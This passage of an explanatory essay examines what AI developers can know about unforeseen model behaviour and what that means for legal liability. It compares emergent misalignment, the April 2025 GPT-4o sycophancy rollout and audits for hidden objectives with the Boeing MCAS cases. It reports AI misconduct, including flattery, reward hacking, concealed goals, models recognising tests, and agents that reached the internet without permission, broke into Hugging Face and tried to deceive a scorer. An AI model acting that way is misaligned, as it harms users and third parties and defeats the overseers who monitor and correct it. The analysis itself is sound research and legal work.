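That conclusion seems too reassuring for other kinds of training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. Small models are also susceptible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% in four open models, the smallest with 7 billion weights, after training on subtly harmful medical, legal and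 security advice. The size threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found probably applies more to insecure code than to emergent misalignment in general. Stopping early also helps only a developer who is already testing for the right problem. Even when training stopped at the point judged safe, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two most susceptible models behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

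These experiments trained models on written examples, which carry much more information than a reward does. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers in one subject. The model became misaligned in other subjects too, although the grader never gave it a villainous answer to copy. When they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar spread of misalignment from reward hacking, meaning cheating to earn rewards.

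### What changes inside the model

A model fine-tuned on insecure code can start admiring dictators. Wang and colleagues looked for the link in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad examples. They then strengthened or weakened these features, a technique called steering, and checked how the model's answers changed.

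The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions improved their answers. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text. Fine-tuning then rewards bad code. A model that is a little more like an unscrupulous character is more likely to write bad code, so training strengthens that character, along with its opinions about money, power and other people. As with the creature metaphors, fine-tuning amplified something that was already there. Some of the reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

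Vetter and colleagues tested this explanation on their four open models, and the results supported most of it. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning had produced. Strengthening random features had almost no effect, so the result depends on which feature is strengthened. But only a fifth of the features they had chosen as likely causes produced misalignment, and a large rise in a feature's activity did not predict a large effect. The word "persona" also suggests more unity than researchers have established. According to *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a leading theory of personas does not predict how coherent the character produced by fine-tuning will be.

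They also looked for the source of the features in a million web documents, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. The features responded most to recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning the models on those stories did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine's phrasing seems to matter. A developer who searched its data for evil robots might therefore remove a lot of fiction but leave in the material more likely to cause misalignment.

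### Not knowing the behavior, the cause or the conditions

A developer that says it "didn't know" may mean that it had not noticed a behavior, could not explain it, or could not predict when it would appear. Each case calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

During their persona research, Wang and colleagues discovered that an internal version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users without being prompted to. OpenAI had trained this model to answer every request and used it for evaluations. The researchers think the behavior probably spread from the training that taught the model never to refuse. OpenAI's ignorance was of the simplest kind, because it did not know the behavior existed and could not have warned anyone or looked for a cause until the researchers found it.

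The goblins, by contrast, had appeared in OpenAI's statistics since November 2025. The company didn't find the cause until the following spring, and by then it had begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained the habit. A developer can suppress a behavior it doesn't understand, as OpenAI did with the Codex instruction, but it can't tell whether it is about to train the same behavior into its next model.

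The conditions that trigger a behavior are harder to establish, because a model can pass tests that don't include them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

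In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. It also gave them in 8.7% of responses to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. Further training does not necessarily remove such triggers. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations passed the standard tests but could still fail when the prompt contained cues related to code.

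Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, also revised a finding from Betley's original study. Its "educational" control had seemed to show that training on insecure code was harmless when the user had asked for the code. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and found significant misalignment when their questions included cues from the training prompts. The standard questions had lacked these cues, so the earlier result was not a measurement error.

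Boeing had written down the conditions that activated MCAS, and it needed to work out what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. In contrast, nobody wrote the fishing trip into GPT-4o as a condition. Dubiński's team knew which cues to try because they had put the poisoned fish in the training data themselves. A developer that had collected its data from many sources would have far more cues to try and would not know which of them mattered.

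### Is it just a bug?

Software has always done things its makers did not intend, and engineers find and fix these bugs. One could say that a trained habit is simply another bug. OpenAI uses the word for conflicts with its *Model Spec*, and its investigation of the goblins resembled ordinary debugging. OpenAI noticed a symptom, searched for the cause, found a faulty component and repaired it.

The comparison works up to a point. A software bug, in the usual sense, is a departure from a specification. Suppose an insurer's billing program should add 10% tax but adds 1% because a programmer typed 0.01. The engineers can check the bill against the specification to see that it is wrong, trace the error to one line, correct it, and rerun the old bills to confirm the fix.

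OpenAI wanted a playful assistant, but no rule stated how many goblins were too many. By its own account, a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was how often they appeared, so an engineer could have checked any one response and passed it. There was also no line to correct, and deleting the reward signal only kept it from affecting future training. The habit remained in models that OpenAI had already trained and in the fine-tuning data it had already collected. OpenAI's post similarly contrasts the goblins, which crept in gradually, with "model bugs" that show up in a measurement and lead back to a specific change.

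Some unwanted behavior comes from an ordinary bug in the training software. If a program scores a model's code by running tests, and the tests accept code that cheats, an engineer can find the faulty test. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of bias a specification failure, because a correct checker would have distinguished good answers from bad ones. But when the reward comes from people's preferences and people prefer flattery, the reward may accurately reflect what they liked, as the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophancy may have done. A model can then learn to flatter people without any component malfunctioning.

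The MCAS code did what Boeing had required, so it was not a bug in the narrow sense either. The fault lay in the requirement. But a reviewer could have read that requirement and asked what would happen if the single sensor failed, whereas developers of a trained model have to look at its behavior to find out what they have built. OpenAI discovered the bias toward creatures only by comparing the scores of many outputs.

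The spread of habits is also hard to treat as a defect because developers depend on it. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI study, reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens of tests, including tests outside the subjects used in training. The insurer can correct its tax rate without affecting anything else in the billing program, but a model that applied its training only to the situations it was trained on would be of little use for new questions.

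## How developers find out, and what their tests miss

In many courts, a maker has to answer for risks it could have known about as well as those it did know about. Boeing could have learned a good deal about MCAS from its own files, which contained the system's requirement and the judgment of a test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. A trained model has no such requirement, so "could have known" has to mean that the developer had some way to look for the behavior and would probably have found it that way. Developers have five main ways to look for unforeseen behavior.

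| Method | What the developer does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Runs the model on prepared prompts and scores the answers | Faults for which nobody wrote a prompt or a score |
| Hands-on testing | Has experienced staff talk with the model at length | Rare faults, and faults that testers sense but can't name |
| User trials (A/B tests) | Gives a small share of users the new model and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users | Faults that users enjoy |
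| Audits | Has investigators search for hidden behavior, sometimes with access to weights and training data | Faults that don't fit any of the investigators' guesses |
| Monitoring | Watches real use and reads complaints | Nothing in principle, but it starts only once the model is running |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used every method except the audit on the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the behavior still reached the public. The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and of fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

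For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If the users' signal has a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.54 to 0.48. If it has two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.56 to 0.48. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight toward pleasing the user would look harmless if the developer tested them separately, but together they would reverse the result.

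Users' ratings may favor flattery. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who has just shared a business plan is not a neutral judge of a reply that praises it.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including the ones that tested behavior. The small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to follow overall progress. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on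 the model, but had not made their work part of the release process.

The hands-on testers, experienced model designers who know the *Model Spec* well, came closest to finding the problem. In these sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", some testers worried about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update. Lambert estimates that a release like this one involves hundreds of signals, and he thinks researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure made the decision especially hard.

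OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and completed it the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It made a quick change to the system prompt that night and, starting Monday, restored the previous model over about 24 hours. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

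OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterward it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations when announcing even small updates. After making these promises, it stayed silent about the goblins for months.

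### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI knew of the hazard well before April. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the *Model Spec* discouraged it. The company also knew that it had changed the rewards and that its testers had doubts. But by its own account, nobody there had described the behavior or pointed to an example of it. A tester who says that a model feels off might be reacting to something minor, such as too many exclamation marks. OpenAI therefore could not have known from the testers' remarks that the model was sycophantic, but the remarks were a good reason to spend another week investigating.

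OpenAI could have found this out with fairly little effort, though. A tester can confidently state a mistaken opinion and see whether the model agrees. If the updated model had agreed only one time in five, 15 such conversations would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) of exposing the problem.

A developer can imagine thousands of possible faults, and it is easy to name the missing test afterward. That is a fair defense of OpenAI's failure to expect goblins, but a weak one for sycophancy, which researchers already knew about and which OpenAI, in its own rules, had instructed its models to avoid.

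Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in his field thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He disagrees and blames an error in training and evaluation. OpenAI's account fits his reading, but it is also the source of nearly all the evidence about what happened inside the company. People have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, so whether the company missed a fault or ignored it now matters in court.

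### How much a clean result proves

The flattering GPT-4o probably misbehaved so often that a handful of the right tests would have caught it. Rare behavior is much harder to find. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its conversations. One test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a completely clean run becomes unlikely, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

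n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3.

If n tests show no instance of a behavior, the 95% upper bound p on its rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model has many users, the behavior could still occur many times even after a large number of clean tests.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Cases this allows in 100 million conversations |
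|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had started just one conversation a week, they would have reached 100 million conversations in about a day and a half.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a model that passes 10,000 tests may have no fault at all. But to lower that limit to one case in 100 million conversations, a developer would need to run 300 million tests without a failure.

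In practice the ceiling is usually higher than the one in the table. The formula assumes independent tests, but a set of 10,000 may consist of 100 scenarios that the developer ran 100 times each. If the fault depends on the scenario, the developer has effectively sampled only 100 cases, and the ceiling rises to 3%, or three million conversations. Developers also often use another model to score the answers, and if it catches only half of the bad ones, the ceiling doubles.

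The most serious weakness is that the bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations that run past 200 messages, and one real conversation in 500 gets that long. The fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, or 10,000 times in 100 million. A developer whose test conversations all stop at 20 messages could run a million of them without seeing it. The table's upper bound would then be 300 cases, and the true number would be more than 30 times higher.

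Developers can use the same arithmetic to their advantage by concentrating their tests on risky situations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in crisis. If a developer tests 10,000 realistic conversations of this kind and finds no fault, the ceiling on the fault rate within that group is 0.03%. The group accounts for 100,000 of every 100 million conversations, so the ceiling there is 30 faulty conversations instead of 30,000. This works only for situations that testers think of, and few would have thought of fishing trips.

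User trials avoid part of this problem, since real users bring their own situations. But the developer still needs a measurement that detects the fault. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update used real conversations and measured what users liked, so people who enjoyed the flattery would have raised the model's score.

### When a model can recognize a test

Even realistic tests may mislead developers if the model can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks assume a model's behavior under test reliably predicts its behavior in use. An aircraft maker can rely on the same assumption for a system like MCAS, which moved the stabilizer in response to its inputs whether or not anyone was evaluating it.

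Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

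These scores probably overstate what a model notices by itself, because the researchers asked it directly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. A model that recognizes a test may also behave no differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

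Developers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified tests far more often than its predecessor, but it raised the possibility on its own less often.

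If a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does, only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests reveal anything about its behavior with real users. The ceiling on misbehavior then rises tenfold, from 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations to 300,000. The developer doesn't know which 1,000 tests those were, or whether the model failed to recognize one test in ten or one in a hundred. Adding more tests of the same recognizable kind helps very little.

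Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions have no consequences. They recommend that developers publish, alongside each test result, a measure of how recognizable the test is. A developer that knows its tests are easy to recognize has less excuse for treating a clean result as proof of safety.

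### Searching a model for something hidden

In an audit, investigators look for faults that nobody has listed. Researchers usually can't tell how well audits work, since they don't know what hidden faults a given model has, if any. Marks and colleagues, from Anthropic and other organizations, got around this in 2025 by training a model to pursue whatever it believed would be rewarded and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

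Three of the four teams found it, according to the review of earlier work in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies. This supports the idea that a developer can know things about its model that outsiders cannot, but the evidence comes from only four teams and one model. The teams also knew that they were looking for concerning behavior, whereas the auditors of a commercial model don't know whether there is anything to find. The organizers could not run the game again with the same people because they revealed the answer afterward.

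*AuditBench* is a larger, repeatable version in which an AI agent replaces the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. One copy flattered users, one subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everybody else normally. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the combinations gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and submitted 10 guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

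With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most helpful tools let it manipulate the conversation in ways a normal chat window does not allow, with a second model generating many varied prompts for it.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
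| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models, but even the best of them did worse than the three leading tools, none of which requires access to the weights. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, although the comparison is loose. The successful teams in 2025 could search the training data, but none of the agent's tools did so. A different investigator might also have made better use of the internal evidence.

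Success depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. A developer doesn't know which type its own product resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real faults, which spread through a model during long training, may be harder to find than behaviors planted through short training.

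In some attempts the agent had the evidence and still missed the behavior. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described the escalating enthusiasm but mistook it for sycophancy. Like OpenAI's testers in April 2025, it had noticed something without working out what it was. A developer's files may therefore contain evidence of a fault that nobody there has recognized, and courts will have to decide how much of that evidence counts as something the developer could have known.

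### Late discovery in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of cybersecurity skills, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On July 16, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

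OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. The chronology below combines its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with two press accounts of its technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
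| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents. On-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue. |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails. It repairs the service and resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
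| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

OpenAI therefore learned that its agents had attacked another company on July 20, about a week after the attack's peak and four days after the victim had announced it. By the end of May, OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' communication and recorded that the agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not known about the message board or understood the significance of the communication.

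On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so the outside review did not cover the missed warnings in May and June or the days when OpenAI traced the attack. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

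The outside review also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents broke in. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21, it wrote that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. More than a month passed between OpenAI learning what its agents had done and the public getting a reliable account of why.

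The evaluation measured whether agents could solve difficult security problems. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning and could have shown whether the agents were staying within their limits. It used these monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

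That estimate applies to the system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident, so it doesn't prove that the July version would have caught the agents in time. The warnings in May and June are stronger evidence that OpenAI could have known earlier, because its own staff had already seen them. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings should have led to an earlier response. It now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

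## Who is responsible when the maker did not know

Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board and some of the company's leaders did not. Whether OpenAI "knew" about the board depends on the legal claim, because claims differ in what knowledge they require. A prosecutor alleging fraud has to prove that somebody knew the truth and deceived another person about it, while a family suing over a defective product may not have to prove anything about what the maker knew.

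### A scale of knowledge

The table starts with the claim that requires the most knowledge. It follows US law, which varies from state to state.

| Claim | What the maker must have known |
|---|---|
| Fraud | The truth, while deceiving somebody about it |
| Fraud through willful blindness | Enough to think the truth highly probable, followed by deliberate steps to avoid confirming it |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonably careful maker would have found out |
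| Failure to warn, under strict liability | Nothing, if the best science of the day could have revealed the risk |
| Defective design, under strict liability | In some states, nothing at all |

Under strict liability a maker pays for the harm that its defective product causes, however careful it was.

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, people can't escape a fraud charge by deliberately avoiding the facts. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong company had bought a rival's deep fryer and copied nearly everything except its appearance. It then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The court required a belief that the fact was highly probable and a deliberate effort not to learn it, and found that the company had met both requirements. An AI developer would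 meet this test if it thought its model was probably encouraging suicidal users and told its staff not to check, but not if the possibility had never occurred to it.

A developer that did not know about a fault in its model could still be negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a test for flattery costs $200,000 and catches the fault 80% of the time. The developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its model has the fault, which would do $50 million of harm before anyone noticed. The test is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $4 million, so skipping it is careless. If the developer has no particular reason to suspect that fishing trips make its model hostile, it might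 put the chance at one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, a test for that is worth $40. Automated audits make testing cheaper, so an omission that is reasonable this year may be negligent next year.

### Boeing's crime

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing on January 7, 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots needed to move from the previous 737 to the MAX. Boeing wanted nothing stricter than "Level B" training, which a pilot can complete on a tablet in a few hours. The next major step up was full-flight simulator training, which costs airlines millions.

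According to the account Boeing accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the company told the FAA's training group in June 2015 that MCAS could act only during a high-speed, wind-up turn, a test maneuver that passengers would never experience. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA officials who judged whether the plane was airworthy about the change, but it did not tell the training group, which provisionally approved Level B pilot training in August 2016 based on the old description.

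On November 15, 2016, a Boeing employee who dealt with the group ran into MCAS at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. He had a point about their earlier statements, since people who believe what they say are not committing fraud. But both men now knew, and a week later Boeing proposed deleting MCAS from the group's report on the ground that it lay outside normal flight. The conspiracy that Boeing admitted starts in November 2016, eight months after the company first asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crime was therefore letting the regulator keep relying on a description that the two men knew was false, rather than the omission itself.

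Boeing agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions. The penalty equaled what Boeing had saved through the deception on simulator training. In 2022 the trial court held that relatives of the dead were victims of the crime because the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them.

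Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the group. A jury acquitted him on March 23, 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The jury took less than two hours, and AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* suggests that it accepted his defense that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. Boeing's admission still stood after the verdict, because it bound only the company and the jury had to decide only whether the evidence against one man left a reasonable doubt. Under US law, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and partly for its benefit, and prosecutors can convict the company without first convicting an individual.

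The criminal case continued for four more years, according to a chronology in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud program. In December 2024 the court rejected a proposed guilty plea. On May 29, 2025, the department and Boeing signed an agreement not to prosecute that raised the total penalty to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, so Boeing owed a further $243.6 million. The agreement also required another $444.5 million for the families and at least $455 million for compliance, quality and safety programs.

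Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal failed to "secure the necessary accountability". FlightGlobal reported that he had no power to refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors. The families asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit to intervene and lost on March 31, 2026. In its decision, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court held that the department had consulted the families adequately and that victims' rights law gave the court no authority to review the merits of a dismissal. The court refused a rehearing on May 22, and the ruling took effect on June 18. Boeing has therefore admitted a crime but has not been convicted of it, and prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the new agreement.

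### Boeing's civil liability

Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, so the victims' families did not have to prove any deception. On November 10, 2021, the two sides filed a joint motion in which Boeing admitted that it had produced an airplane with an "unsafe condition" that was a proximate cause of the families' losses. AviationPros reported that Boeing also agreed that the pilots were not at fault. The judge approved the arrangement five days later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) makes Boeing liable for all proven compensatory damages and limits any trial to deciding the amount.

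Most families settled. Two that did not settle went to trial, where juries awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

In return, Boeing avoided punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct and which would have centered the trial on what the company knew. The order also stopped the families from gathering further evidence on liability. Victims can receive compensation faster under strict liability because nobody has to prove who knew what, but that question can then go unanswered. This could be a real loss in AI cases, where a lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to see a developer's test results.

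### Risks that nobody could have known

Courts have disagreed for decades over whether a maker should pay for a danger that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. The New Jersey Supreme Court took the strictest position in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers made ill by asbestos sued its makers, who argued that when they sold their products, medical science had not yet recognized the danger to people who worked with asbestos. The court refused to allow this argument, known as the state-of-the-art defense. It reasoned that makers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices and would do more safety research if ignorance did not excuse them. It also doubted that juries could sensibly decide what scientists might have discovered if they had tried.

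In *Beshada* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that makers could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if it was unknowable at the time, but nobody can warn of a danger that no one has imagined. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the same court confined *Beshada* to its circumstances. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray from an antibiotic she took as a small child. The court held that a maker must warn of what it knew or should have known, judged by the standard of an expert in its field. But it required the maker to prove that the knowledge had been unavailable, since the maker is in a better position to know what it had learned and when.

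That allocation of proof would matter a lot for AI. A user who can only chat with the model can't show what examining its weights and training data would have revealed, but the developer can at least show what it examined.

California's rule matters most for now, because the largest group of chatbot lawsuits is in its courts. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that even under strict liability a maker need warn only of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. Otherwise, it reasoned, the maker would become the insurer of its product. This rule differs slightly from negligence. If a company knew of a faint risk and reasonably decided that it didn't merit a warning, that would defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim. A risk described only in research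 papers might also count as knowable, even if few ordinary companies would have found it.

Design claims depend less on what the maker knew. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs these with hindsight. Many other states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US law. It covers only foreseeable risks, and the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced them.

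A plaintiff can easily name an alternative design for MCAS, which could have compared both angle-of-attack sensors. This is harder for a trained model. The plaintiff might propose training without a certain reward signal, but would then have to persuade a jury that the resulting model would have answered differently. The only convincing proof may be to train that model.

A plaintiff could also argue that a model that breaks its developer's own rules has a manufacturing defect. Courts hold a maker liable for a unit that departs from its intended design even if the maker took all possible care, and GPT-4o's flattery departed from OpenAI's *Model Spec*. But that rule is meant for the occasional faulty unit, and every user of the flattering GPT-4o got the same weights, so a court would probably treat the weights as the design.

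### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union wrote Directive (EU) 2024/2853 with learning software in mind. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so the known harms from GPT-4o fall outside it. The directive treats software as a product, whether it is in a device or runs on the developer's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm.

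Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One factor a court must consider is how the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. This comes close to rejecting a developer's defense that nobody specified the behavior.

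The directive still keeps a form of the state-of-the-art defense, usually called the development-risk defense. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defense has four limits.

A company is held to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what it actually knew. Published research on emergent misalignment therefore counts against a developer that never read it.

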